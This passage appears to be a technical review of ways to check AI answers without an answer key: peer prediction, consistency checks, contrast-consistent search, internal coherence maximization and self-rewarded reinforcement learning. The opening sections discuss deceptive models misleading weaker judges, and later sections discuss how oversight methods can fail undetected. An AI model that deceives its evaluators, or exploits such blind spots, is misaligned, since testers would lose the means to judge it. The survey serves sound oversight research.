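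Surprisingly, the scores separated honest from deceptive answers better when the expert was much weaker than the participants. Ordinary judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, but peer prediction still worked when the participants were more than 100 times the expert's size. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert has to rely on what it reads, so honest and misleading help affect it more than they affect a strong expert, which can work out the answer alone.

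The scores are less encouraging as a measure of correctness. The correlation between an answer's score and its correctness was 0.19 with an expert of 500 million parameters and −0.16 with one of 7 billion. An ordinary judge of 7 billion parameters reached 0.24. Qiu and colleagues point out that correlations with a yes-or-no outcome tend to be low. Their averages by subject look better for mathematics, where the correlation between average score and average accuracy was 0.80. But it was only 0.02 for the humanities and −0.56 for general knowledge, so a tester who trusted the general-knowledge scores would tend to prefer the worse answers.

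The method can also fail when many participants are deceptive. With four participants and an expert of 7 billion parameters, the scores favoured deception once two or more participants were deceptive. A much smaller expert did better, with mixed results only when three of the four were deceptive. A tester therefore has to know roughly how many participants are honest, just as Jaffe and colleagues have to assume that most judges do better than chance. She also has to choose a suitable expert, and Qiu and colleagues advise trying several on tasks with answer keys. The chosen expert will also suit tasks without keys only if the tasks are similar enough, which is the type of assumption that Garg and colleagues showed to be unavoidable.

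### Consistency checks

Sometimes there is only one model to test, and it may be better at the task than any available judge. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, propose looking for answers that break a rule people are sure of. People may not know how good a difficult chess position is for White, but two boards that are equivalent under the rules of chess must be equally good. They found that a chess engine gave opposing evaluations to such boards. GPT-4 forecast that sports records would alternately improve and worsen over the years, although a record can only improve. An AI judge denied a defendant bail but granted it after the testers added a serious crime to the person's criminal record.

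Each check compares two answers from the same model, so the earlier argument about disagreement between two models applies here too. If a model evaluates two equivalent boards differently, at least one evaluation is wrong, and a tester can prove this without being able to play chess. Matching evaluations may still both be wrong.

For forecasts, the rules come from probability theory. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) includes these four, among others:

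- The probabilities of an event and of its opposite add up to 100%.
- Two wordings of the same question get the same probability.
- If one event implies another, it can't be the more probable of the two.
- The probabilities of two events add up to the same total as the probability that at least one happens plus the probability that both do.

Suppose a model gives rain a probability of 60% and wind 50%, but gives 80% to at least one of them happening and 40% to both. By the laws of probability, the first two forecasts should have the same total as the last two, but the totals are 110% and 120%, so at least one of the four is wrong. By de Finetti's theorem, some other set of forecasts would have a lower total squared error whatever the weather.

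A forecaster who says 50% to every question passes all four checks. The probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%, rewordings get the same number, no event is more probable than what it implies, and both totals in the last rule are 100%. Adding a rule that impossible events get 0% would catch this forecaster, who gives a 50% chance that it will both rain and not rain. But a coherent forecaster with wildly wrong views about the weather would still pass. So methods that use coherence to choose a model's answers, rather than only to find faults in them, need a separate argument that the coherent answers are true.

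A failed check proves an error only if the rule is correct. The chess rule follows from the game itself and the forecasting rules from mathematics, but the bail rule is a judgement about what courts should do. A lawyer might think of an exception, perhaps a conviction so old that it shows how long the defendant has since stayed out of trouble. If the exception is sound, the model's two decisions could both be right, and the testers could not tell this from its answers.

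## Can a model find true answers by making its answers agree with each other?

A consistency check can prove that a model has made a mistake, but it doesn't show which of two conflicting answers to keep. Since 2022, researchers have tried to use consistency to find the true answers without showing the model any correct ones. They call this *unsupervised elicitation*.

### Looking for truth inside the model

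An influential early method ignores what a model writes and reads its *activations*, the numbers it computes internally while processing a text. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, called it *contrast-consistent search*. They wrote out each yes-or-no question with both answers, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and recorded the activations for each version. They then trained a probe to turn the activations into a probability that the version is true. If p⁺ is the probability for the "Yes" version and p⁻ the probability for the "No" version, training the probe means making this penalty as small as possible, averaged over all the questions:

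penalty = (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + (the smaller of p⁺ and p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 100%, as they should for a statement and its denial. A probe that always gave 50% would also make it zero, so the second term penalises that probe by 0.25 per question. Neither term depends on which answer is right.

Burns and colleagues tested the method on ten sets of questions. Averaged over five models, the probe was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct answers. The researchers also tried to mislead one model by starting its prompt with questions answered wrongly. The accuracy of its own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's accuracy stayed above 82%. The model's activations therefore contained information about the right answers that its output no longer reflected.

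The penalty is the same if the probe swaps true and false throughout, so the method finds two groups of answers without showing which group is true. The three-judge method in the previous section has the same ambiguity. Burns and colleagues reported whichever labelling scored better, which requires an answer key. They also described how conjunctions could, in principle, identify the groups without one. Joining a statement from each group with "and" produces a false statement, so whichever group the probe places it in is the false one.

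A more serious problem is that many features other than truth satisfy the rule. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any way of dividing questions into two groups can reach the lowest possible penalty. For example, a probe might answer yes to every question with an odd number of letters and no to the rest. "Are cats mammals?" has 14 letters, so p⁺ is 0, p⁻ is 1, and both terms of the penalty are zero.

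The theorem shows that such probes exist, but not that training finds them, and a simple probe may be unable to count letters. A probe picks up whichever feature is most prominent in the activations. Farquhar and colleagues tested this on probes meant to sort film reviews into positive and negative. When they randomly added "Banana" or "Shed" to the end of each prompt, accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, and many of the probes perfectly separated the Banana prompts from the Shed prompts.

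Real data rarely contain anything that artificial, so they also tried adding an opinion. The prompt described a character called Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, then gave her view of the review, a view they had chosen at random. The probes predicted Alice's view instead of the review's sentiment. In another experiment, the prompt described only Alice's general position, and nearly half the probes still learned her opinion on the cases that position affected.

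The Alice results are more worrying than the Banana result because ordinary text is full of people's opinions. To predict what people write, a model has to keep track of what they believe, and one person's beliefs can be as consistent as the truth. Farquhar and colleagues expect future methods to have the same difficulty separating what a model knows from what a simulated character would say.

They also found that the consistency rule contributed little. A standard statistical technique that finds the direction in which the activations vary most, without a rule about negation, made similar predictions. The method seems to have worked when truth was the most prominent difference between the two versions of a question.

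### Internal coherence maximization

Wen and colleagues responded to this criticism by adding a second requirement, that a model should be able to predict each answer from all the others. Their method, *internal coherence maximization*, looks for a set of true-or-false labels for a whole collection of examples. To score a set, the researchers show a pretrained model all the examples but one, with their labels, and record the probability it gives to the label of the remaining one. They repeat this for every example and add up the logarithms of the probabilities, which gives the *mutual predictability* of the set. They then subtract a penalty for contradictions:

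score = α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions

The weight α is usually 50. A person supplies the rules for what counts as a contradiction. For example, two different answers to the same sum can't both be true.

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four statements:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Cheating on the tests for a program is more harmless than writing correct code.
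4. Writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on the tests.

The table compares four ways of labelling them. The probabilities are invented, and the formula counts each contradictory pair twice.

| Labels for 1, 2, 3, 4 | Probability of each label, given the others | Mutual predictability | Contradictory pairs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, true, false, true | 90% | −0.42 | 0 | −21 |
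| True, false, true, false | 60% | −2.04 | 0 | −102 |
| True, false, false, true | 30% | −4.82 | 0 | −241 |
| True, true, true, true | 95% | −0.21 | 2 | −14 |

The third set does worst because it counts lying as harmless and cheating as harmful, and no single idea of harmlessness fits both. The second set reverses every label in the first. It also follows a single idea, but people seldom use "harmless" to mean harmful in the text the model learned from. The ordinary meaning of the word therefore determines which group is the true one, while contrast-consistent search leaves that open.

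Marking everything true gets the best score in this example despite its contradictions, because identical labels are so easy to predict. Wen and colleagues found that maximising the score alone did leave many contradictions. Their search therefore removes contradictions directly:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, usually eight.
2. Choose another example, preferably one that a consistency rule links to an example with a label.
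3. Show the model all the labelled examples and give the new one the label it finds most probable.
4. If this creates a contradiction, try every consistent way of labelling the pair and keep the one with the highest score.
5. Keep the change if it raises the total score. If it lowers the score, keep it only some of the time, and less often as the search goes on.

Step 5 sometimes accepts a change that lowers the score, so the search can undo early labels that fit together but are wrong. Early on, it accepts a 5-point drop about 61% of the time, and much later less than 1% of the time. The search took two to four steps per example on average. Researchers can then fine-tune the model on the resulting labels or include them as examples in its prompt.

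### Results

Wen and colleagues compared these labels with several alternatives, mostly using Meta's Llama 3 models. TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions, and the task is to judge whether a proposed answer is correct. The GSM8K task is to judge whether a solution to a grade-school math problem is correct, and the Alpaca task is to judge which of two chatbot replies is more helpful and harmless. The table gives the percentage of test items that a model got right after training on each kind of label. The last column shows contrast-consistent search, which trains a probe instead.

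| Task | Correct or human labels | Internal coherence | Labels from GPT-4o | Contrast-consistent search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.1 | 77.0 | 75.1 | 67.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0 | 90.9 | 81.9 | 63.0 |
| Alpaca | 65.5 | 68.0 | 65.2 | 53.0 |
| Author's gender | 80.5 | 79.7 | 77.0 | not tested |

Before this training, the models did little better than chance when asked directly. The TruthfulQA result is surprising because a pretrained model has read the misconceptions many times, though it has also read people correcting them. A likely explanation is that it had learned to tell the two apart, and consistent labels made clear that this was the task.

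The Alpaca result is less impressive than it may seem. The human labels used for training came from one person per item, while the answer key was the majority vote of four people. The method did slightly better than one person's judgments at predicting that vote.

Wen and colleagues were at first very sceptical of results this close to those from correct labels. They reran the experiments after removing the answers from the files, and one of them independently reproduced the findings on another model. Models trained on labels that were as accurate as the method's, but with the errors placed at random, did worse. This suggests that the method's mistakes are consistent with how the model represents the task. Starting the search with labels that were all wrong reduced accuracy only moderately.

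Wen and colleagues acknowledge that Llama's training text may have included the test questions. They point out that they changed the format of the questions and that the models did badly when asked directly. Neither point rules out recall, since well-chosen examples in a prompt might also help a model retrieve memorised answers.

Each item in the author-gender task has two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and the task is to choose the one more likely to be by the man. Five people were right only about 60% of the time, so human labels would have been a poor guide. After training on its own labels, the model was right about 80% of the time, the same as after training on correct labels. The researchers could check its accuracy because the bloggers had reported their own gender.

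In the largest experiment, a pretrained version of Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet labelled which reply in each of 5,000 pairs was more helpful, harmless and honest. Wen and colleagues used the labels to train a *reward model*, which scores replies, and used its scores to train a chatbot. They trained a second chatbot in the same way from Anthropic's human labels. The two did equally well on average, but the one trained without human labels scored higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code.

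A reward model for the larger Claude 4 Opus gave those scores, and it may share some preferences with the chatbots. Tests of the reward models themselves were less favourable to the method. For Claude 4 Sonnet, the reward model trained on 5,000 human labels was more accurate on average than the one trained without them. On two difficult test sets, it was right 66% of the time, while most of the others were near chance. The method did beat training on only 512 human labels. Wen and colleagues conclude that it can bring out only abilities a model already has, so good human labels can still add something.

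### The poem experiment

Wen and colleagues also designed a task that internal coherence maximization should fail. They imagined a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote pairs of poems, and they kept only the pairs in which exactly one poem contained the word "sun". That poem was the right answer. They told a Llama model with 70 billion parameters only to judge which poem was better. With the method, the model did no better than random guessing.

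The correct labels were coherent. Someone shown forty pairs in which the sun poem always wins would soon spot the pattern, and a language model probably would too. But many other sets of labels are coherent in the same way, such as those that favour the more vivid poem or the one with better rhymes. The model had no reason to associate "better" with the sun, and the search chooses among coherent sets only by the probability the model already assigns them.

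Wen and colleagues say that the method works only for concepts that are *salient* to the model, meaning prominent in what it has learned, such as mathematical correctness but not one person's taste in poems. They admit that people still need to state the principles a chatbot should follow and check that the model interprets them as intended. A user can't tell in advance which concepts are salient, though, and a failure can look much like a success. The final labels for the poems, for example, may well have been consistent and easy to predict from one another.

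### Three challenges

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that the test sets described so far are unusually favourable, because truth is the most salient feature, true and false examples are about equally common, and every question has an answer. They built tests that remove each of these advantages.

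They tested a substitute for internal coherence maximization, which takes a lot of computation. In the substitute, which takes less, a model labels examples, then sees its own labels as examples in its prompt and labels everything again, several times over. An earlier study by some of the same researchers found that this produced similarly accurate labels. They also tested contrast-consistent search and probes trained on easy questions with known answers, such as which of two numbers is larger.

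To test other salient features, Canavan and colleagues gave models pairs of solutions to GSM8K problems, one right and one wrong, and asked which was better. In one version, the prompt added that a professor had given one of the two answers, chosen at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation in one solution usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense usually by less than 2. They suggest that the professor's opinion lowers accuracy the most because it is the most salient of the three features.

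In another test, the models read statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact, and the prompt asked whether each was factually correct. For nearly every method, the labels matched the statements' political leaning better than their factual accuracy. For example, a probe might group a true left-wing statement with a false left-wing one. A user who didn't know the facts could easily think the probe had separated true statements from false ones.

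*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposed a way to keep probes from learning features such as Alice's opinion. The method sorts the pairs of activations into clusters and adjusts each cluster separately to remove such features before training the probe. When Canavan and colleagues tried this on the problems with a professor, accuracy hardly improved.

Results were more mixed with unbalanced training data. Before training a probe, researchers subtract the average activations of the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No", so that the probe can't simply learn the final word. If every claim in the training set is true, every "Yes" version is true, so the subtraction should also remove the information about truth. As expected, probes trained only on correct solutions did much worse. But probes trained only on incorrect solutions did as well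 as usual or better, which surprised Canavan and colleagues.

The test closest to a real safety problem used sequences of ten computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran a malicious file. Because nearly all examples would be safe in practice, 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe. Canavan and colleagues measured how often a method scored a random malicious sequence as more suspicious than a random safe one. Random guessing would score 50%. With these training sets, no method that learned from the sequences themselves exceeded 75%. A probe trained on easy questions reached 87% with a model of 70 billion parameters, but only 67% with one of 8 billion.

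They tested unanswerable questions by mixing GSM8K solutions with political claims about what ought to happen, such as that the law should treat the right to bear arms as fundamental. An ideal method would give extreme scores to the sums and middling scores to the political claims. They measured this as

relative confidence = (½ × variance of the scores for sums) / (variance of all the scores together)

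Suppose a method scores correct arithmetic solutions 1 and an equal number of incorrect ones −1. Its relative confidence is 100% if it scores every political claim 0, and 50% if it scores half of them 1 and half −1, because it is then as confident about politics as about arithmetic. Every unsupervised or easy-to-hard method had a relative confidence below 60%, even those that ranked correct solutions above incorrect ones more than 80% of the time. Canavan and colleagues note that mixing arithmetic with politics is unrealistic, and that some methods simply separated the two kinds of text.

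Canavan and colleagues also tried combining several probes, and training one probe on easy labelled questions and hard unlabelled ones together. Both helped in some tests, but neither was reliable. They studied a fairly wide range of methods but, unlike Wen and colleagues, didn't fine-tune any models. Their results therefore give strong reason for caution about internal coherence maximization but don't directly measure its failures.

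Their warning about practical use applies whichever method is best. Unsupervised elicitation is most useful where nobody has an answer key. If a method labelled statements by politics instead of truth there, nothing would alert its users, who might learn of the failure only after a disaster. They give the example of using such a method to find out whether AI systems are breaking the law in ways people wouldn't notice. Good results on school maths problems would be weak evidence that the method could detect such lawbreaking.

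### Why coherence might favour the truth

It is surprising that the methods work at all if many false sets of answers are coherent. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* explains their success by treating coherence as a preference for sets of answers that are easy to compress. It defines the coherence of a set as the logarithm of the product of the probabilities that a model gives each answer after seeing the ones before it.

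Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia and for the city where the Australian parliament meets. It gives these probabilities to the possible pairs of answers:

| | Parliament in Canberra | Parliament in Sydney |
|---|---|---|
| Capital is Canberra | 44% | 1% |
| Capital is Sydney | 36% | 19% |

The model answers Sydney, with a probability of 55%, when asked only for Australia's capital. It answers Canberra, with a probability of 80%, when asked only where parliament sits. This pair of answers has a joint probability of 36%, while Canberra for both has a joint probability of 44%. Choosing the most coherent pair therefore corrects the mistake about the capital.

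A code that gives shorter descriptions to more probable things needs about 1.2 bits for the coherent pair and 1.5 for the other, so the most coherent set of answers also has the shortest description. Statisticians often use a penalty on long descriptions, called *regularisation*, to stop a learner from fitting chance patterns in its data. Here the pretrained model determines which descriptions are short, so human guidance enters the search through that model even though the search uses no labels.

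The paper proves guarantees for a learner that does have some labels. This learner knows the correct answers to N questions drawn at random from a larger set. It chooses the answers for the whole set that do best on those N questions after subtracting a penalty that grows with the length of their description. Let L be the number of bits the pretrained model needs to describe the true answers. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

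accuracy ≥ 1 − √((4L + 2 log₂ e + 2 log₂(1/δ)) / N)

With 1,000 labelled questions and δ set at 5%, the guaranteed accuracy is about 70% if the true answers take 20 bits to encode and about 36% if they take 100. If the model assigns the true answers a very low probability, the guarantee is too weak to be useful.

According to the main theorem, the guaranteed minimum accuracy is highest when the description lengths come from the model whose probabilities are closest to those of the process that generates the correct answers. The paper argues that a pretrained model is the closest approximation anyone can obtain in practice, because it has learned from the largest sample of text.

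The theorem holds only if δ is so small that log₂(1/δ) is much larger than the typical description length. If the true answers take 20 bits, δ has to be far below one in a million. If log₂(1/δ) is 200 and there are 1,000 labelled questions, the guaranteed accuracy is at least 63 percentage points below the expected accuracy, and each bit of mismatch between the model and the true process lowers it by only about 0.3 points more. So the theorem ranks models by a small correction to a very pessimistic guarantee. The paper warns that a method can have the best worst-case guarantee and still perform worse than others on typical tasks, and it reports no direct comparison with other kinds of regularisation.

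The theorem also does not cover searches without labelled examples, which are the kind internal coherence maximization uses and so the case that matters most for it. The paper conjectures that maximising coherence alone gives nearly the same result as the learner with labels, because the pretrained model has already absorbed its training examples. This would hold only for a suitable number of unlabelled questions, and the argument for it relies on unproved approximations. The definition of coherence also assumes that the order of the answers does not matter, which is only roughly true of language models.

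A model can also match its training text closely and still give a high probability to false sayings, such as the one about lightning. The paper's case for pretrained models is strongest on questions that most writers get right.

Small experiments support parts of the theory. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters answered 100 GSM8K questions, then repeatedly answered some of them again after seeing its answers to the others. Averaged over 100 runs, its accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% after 40 rounds. On questions left out of the process, it rose from about 30% to 40%. Accuracy in the best round of each run averaged 45.9%, so it had usually fallen from its peak by the end. The paper recommends stopping early, but finding the most accurate round requires an answer key.

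### Coherent but false

Philosophers have long objected that a coherent set of beliefs can be false. Moritz Schlick argued in 1934 that if coherence were the test of truth, a fairy tale without contradictions would be as true as a history book. In the Australian example, suppose another model gives 55% to Canberra as the capital, 80% to Sydney as the seat of parliament, and 44% to Sydney as both, which is the most probable pair of answers. Maximising coherence then replaces the correct answer about the capital with a false one.

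*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* replies that the search starts from what the pretrained model has learned. A conspiracy theory conflicts with much of what the model has read, so the model gives it a low probability however well its parts fit together. The method works only if the complete set of true answers is more probable than an average set drawn from the model, although individual true answers may be improbable. The paper accepts that the search may otherwise settle on a coherent set of false answers.

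This reply is good for conspiracy theories but weak for mistakes that most writers share. C. I. Lewis's 1946 argument about witnesses explains the difference. If several unreliable witnesses independently tell the same story, it is probably true, because there are many ways to be wrong. Suppose two witnesses each have a 30% chance of naming the right person among 100 suspects, and otherwise name one of the other 99 at random. If they name the same person, the chance that they are right is about 95%. If the second witness just repeats the first, the chance is still 30%.

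A pretrained model has learned from a very large number of writers. If their mistakes are scattered, true answers fit together best, so a method that looks for coherence will tend to find them. This probably explains much of these methods' success on arithmetic and on questions about well-documented facts. But when writers have copied a mistake from one another, their agreement is only slightly stronger evidence than one person's word.

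Repeatedly revising answers to make them coherent can also make them fit together in ways that have nothing to do with truth. In one experiment from the paper, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered twelve scientific questions and four emotional ones, such as a message from someone who had just lost a job. It then rewrote its answers in light of one another over 2,048 rounds. The scientific answers took on the style of the emotional ones, and an explanation of photosynthesis became "a sacred invitation to explore the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". The answers became more alike, but there was no sign that they became more accurate. The paper describes this set-up as lightly cherry-picked and says that two others gave less consistent results.

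The paper compares the end state of such a process to *reflective equilibrium*, a term that John Rawls made famous in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A person seeking it goes back and forth between general moral principles and judgments about particular cases, revising either until they fit. For example, someone who believes that promises always bind, but also that it is right to break a lunch appointment to help an injured stranger, can reach equilibrium by allowing exceptions to the principle.

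Philosophers disagree about whether support in a reflective equilibrium should run in one direction or both ways, since mutual support looks circular. The paper finds a similar contrast between two ways of scoring answers. Its own definition predicts each answer only from earlier ones, while internal coherence maximization predicts each from all the others. If the order of answers makes no difference, the one-way definition gives the probability of the whole set. The two-way score has no such simple meaning, and it can reward answers for supporting one another even if nothing else supports them, which is why the last row of the table of labels gets a high score.

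The paper's historical example is the defence of slavery, which it says people came to reject because it was inconsistent with universal human rights. But consistency alone didn't require a slaveholder to reject slavery, because he could instead deny that the rights were universal, as many did. The paper attributes such changes to new observations that the old view couldn't accommodate, and those observations came from outside the slaveholder's beliefs. It leaves open whether a model's training and later evidence are enough to single out one equilibrium.

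## Does a model reason better when it is rewarded for its own confidence?

In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a language model writes several solutions to a problem and a program checks each final answer against an answer key. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the solutions that passed. Since 2025, researchers have tried replacing the checker with a signal from the model itself, usually a measure of its confidence.

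### Three signals

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, introduced a method called Intuitor, which rewards *self-certainty*. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each one it gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Self-certainty measures how far those probabilities are from being equal:

self-certainty = average, over the tokens of the solution, of −(1/V) × Σ log(V × p)

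Here V is the vocabulary size, and the sum covers the probability p of every token, so the score can be computed without knowing the right answer. With a vocabulary of four tokens, a step scores 0 if the model gives each token 25%, 0.05 if it gives them 40%, 20%, 20% and 20%, and 2.08 if it gives them 97%, 1%, 1% and 1%.

Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, reward low *entropy*, −Σ p log p, which also measures how spread out the probabilities are. In the same three cases the entropy is 1.39, 1.33 and 0.17, so entropy and self-certainty put them in the same order. The main difference is that self-certainty gives every token equal weight, so it depends heavily on how improbable the model makes the thousands of tokens it doesn't choose.

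The third signal is a majority vote. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) sample 64 solutions to each question and treat the most common final answer as correct. Solutions that reach that answer get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0. They call the method test-time reinforcement learning because the model trains on the questions it is tested on. The vote needs short answers that a program can compare, so it works for math problems but not for essays.

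All three methods use the same training algorithm, GRPO, which compares each solution's reward with the average for that question. If every solution to a question earns the same reward, the model learns nothing from that question.

### How the gains compare with real answers

Zhao and colleagues trained small models on 7,500 competition problems from the MATH collection, once with the answer key and once with self-certainty alone. They also tried a majority vote on some models. The table gives the percentage of test items each model got right.

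| Model | Test | Before | Answer key | Self-certainty | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | GSM8K | 67.3 | 82.6 | 79.2 | 82.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | MATH | 54.4 | 63.6 | 61.2 | 63.6 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | Writing code | 9.3 | 8.5 | 15.3 | 8.6 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | MATH | 67.4 | 75.8 | 77.0 | not tested |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | MATH | 43.6 | 49.4 | 47.6 | 47.2 |
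| OLMo 2, 7 billion | MATH | 30.2 | 37.4 | 37.2 | not tested |

On mathematics, the internal signals worked nearly as well as the answer key. The coding result is more surprising, because the model trained only on mathematics. Zhao and colleagues think self-certainty helped because it rewards the whole text of a solution, not just the final answer, so the model learned to reason in words before writing a program.

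Zuo and colleagues report larger gains from voting. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard competition problems, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on 500 MATH problems. They report that voting did nearly as well as training on the test questions with their real answers. The model had practised on these questions, so the scores aren't held-out results, but it also improved on mathematics sets it hadn't practised on.

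Across six models, voting added between 7 and 40 percentage points on the MATH problems but at most 4.9 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, where the mathematics model got slightly worse.

### How much of the gain is formatting?

Zhao and colleagues tested a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Before training, it scored 0.2%, mostly because it produced repetitive nonsense when given instructions in a chat format. After training that rewarded its own confidence, it scored 71.1%. It can't have learned school arithmetic from its own confidence, so most of the gain must come from learning to write coherent replies.

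Prabhudesai and colleagues tested this explanation by training the same models with a reward for correct formatting alone. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model already fine-tuned to follow instructions, the average score over five tests was 50.2% before training, 52.8% with the formatting reward and 57.7% with the entropy reward. So about a third of the gain could come from better formatting. Rewards assigned at random also produced 52.8%. The entropy reward beat majority voting on average, but its lead came entirely from the 30 AIME problems, and the two methods were level on the other four tests.

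Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch* (which isn't about the theorems of that name), counted right answers separately from well-formatted ones. On 500 MATH problems, a Qwen model of 3 billion parameters initially got 291 right but formatted only 260 of those properly. After 20 training steps it got 289 right and formatted 288 of them. A strict marker would have recorded 28 more correct answers, although the model had solved two fewer problems. After 40 steps it solved 261, all in the proper format. (Zhang and colleagues give 235 for that last total, but their own breakdown shows that 235 is the number of wrong answers.)

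Training with an answer key also improves formatting, so Zhao and colleagues' comparison of the two training methods is still fair. But the counts undermine the claim that the model reasons better.

### Why confidence can help

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that all these signals have the same basic effect, which they call *sharpening*. Training makes the model more likely to give the answers it already prefers, which helps if those answers are mostly right.

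Suppose a model faces 100 questions. On 60 of them, the right answer is the model's most common answer and comes up 55% of the time. On the other 40, a wrong answer is the most common, and the right one comes up 20% of the time. If the model answers each question once, it gets 41 right on average. If training sharpens the model until it always gives its most common answer, it will get 60 right. But if the right answer is the most common one on only 20 questions, the same training lowers the expected score from 27 to 20.

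The model that reaches 60 hasn't learned the answer to any question. A user could have got the same 60 from the original model by sampling many solutions and taking a vote, though this would take more computation per question.

Zuo and colleagues found that trained models did better than a vote among the original model's answers. Sharpening the model's answers to each question separately could at most match that vote, so training on some questions probably improves answers to others. If the vote is right on most questions, training strengthens the habits that led to those answers, such as writing out each step, and these habits can then correct mistakes on other questions. As the model improves, its votes become more accurate, and so do the rewards based on them.

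### Does confidence track correctness?

The training algorithm compares solutions to the same question, so it only needs the right ones to score higher than the wrong ones, and the scores don't have to be calibrated. A self-certainty score isn't a percentage. To convert it into a probability of being right, you would need an answer key to learn how often solutions with that score are correct.

Prabhudesai and colleagues found that accuracy and confidence rose together during training. Confidence in the last few tokens, where the answer usually is, was the best guide to accuracy, while confidence early in a solution had little connection to it. The shared rise is weak evidence of a link between them, though, since almost any two things that improve during training will rise together.

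A better test compares the self-certainty of right and wrong solutions. Zhao and colleagues did this on 500 MATH problems and found that right solutions scored significantly higher. The gap was clearest in the model trained on self-certainty, clearer even than in the one trained with the answer key.

*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found the reverse for programs. Training on internal signals raised the model's certainty about right and wrong programs alike, so certainty became a poorer guide to which ones worked. The model trained with real test cases kept a clearer gap in certainty between the two. The studies differ in subject, model and length of training. Zhao and colleagues' smaller models trained for 58 steps, while Jin and colleagues made their comparison after 105, so the separation may fade with longer training.

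Both comparisons pool solutions to different questions, which can make confidence look more useful than it is. If a model is confident and right on every easy question but unsure and wrong on every hard one, its confidence separates right solutions from wrong ones perfectly across the pool. But the model can't learn anything about correctness by comparing solutions to the same question, because they are all right or all wrong.

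Further training can also make a model's confidence a less reliable guide to its accuracy. OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 technical report showed that the pretrained model's confidence on multiple-choice exam questions closely matched its success rate, but that the match got worse after fine-tuning.

Specialist subjects are harder for this method. Ma, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Less Data Approximates More*, tested a Qwen model of 3 billion parameters on three specialist benchmarks, mostly about cybersecurity, and one of general knowledge. When labelled examples were scarce, self-certainty averaged 49.4% and training on real answers averaged 49.2%. With the full set of labels, self-certainty averaged 50.7% and real answers 57.0%. On one specialist benchmark, self-certainty raised the score from 31.8% to only 33.4%, while real answers raised it to 44.9%. They point out that a model can stay certain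 throughout a mistaken line of reasoning. They use checked examples of reasoning to hold the model back where its confidence doesn't build up towards the answer.

Their standard for confidence is looser than calibration. They ask only that a model's most confident answers be right more often than its answers overall, because people can review the rest. This suits a hospital or a security team better than requiring that answers given with 40% confidence be right 40% of the time, but testing whether a model meets the standard still requires an answer key.

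### When the majority is wrong

Suppose a model writes ten solutions to the problem about Arnel's pencils. Six leave out the 10 pencils he kept, divide 40 by ten boxes and answer 4. Three correctly answer 5, and one answers 8. A majority vote gives a reward of 1 to each of the six wrong solutions and 0 to the other four.

The average reward is 0.6, so the training algorithm makes the answer 4 more probable and the other two less probable. Suppose each round of training doubles the weight of the rewarded answer relative to the others, and the model then votes again. The table compares this with training on the answer key.

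| | Share answering 4, after voting | Share answering 5, after voting | Share answering 5, after training with the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 30% | 30% |
| After one round | 75% | 19% | 46% |
| After two rounds | 86% | 11% | 63% |
| After three rounds | 92% | 6% | 77% |

*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this cycle, in which a popular wrong answer earns the reward and its share of the vote grows each round. It proposes verifying answers with tools before the vote. That should catch many errors, but a calculator wouldn't catch this one, because 40 divided by 10 is 4.

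Taking more samples makes the problem worse. If the model gives the wrong answer, 4, with a probability of 60% and the right answer, 5, with a probability of 30%, the right answer has about an 11% chance of outnumbering the wrong one in ten samples and less than a 1% chance in 64. More samples give a better estimate of the model's usual answer, which is wrong here.

A confidence reward might avoid this problem. If the model were surer of each step in the three solutions that reach 5, those solutions would earn the higher reward even though they are in the minority. But the model can also be surer of a familiar mistake than of a correct solution it seldom writes.

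The vote fails in a different way when there is no real majority. The model in Kalai and colleagues' example gave three different birthdays in three attempts. If two out of ten guesses happened to match, the vote would reward that date, and the model would learn to give it consistently. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) argues that voting can amplify noise when agreement is weak, and proposes rewarding an answer only when agreement is strong. This rule would stop the model from learning a random birthday, but not from learning a mistake that nine in ten of its solutions share.

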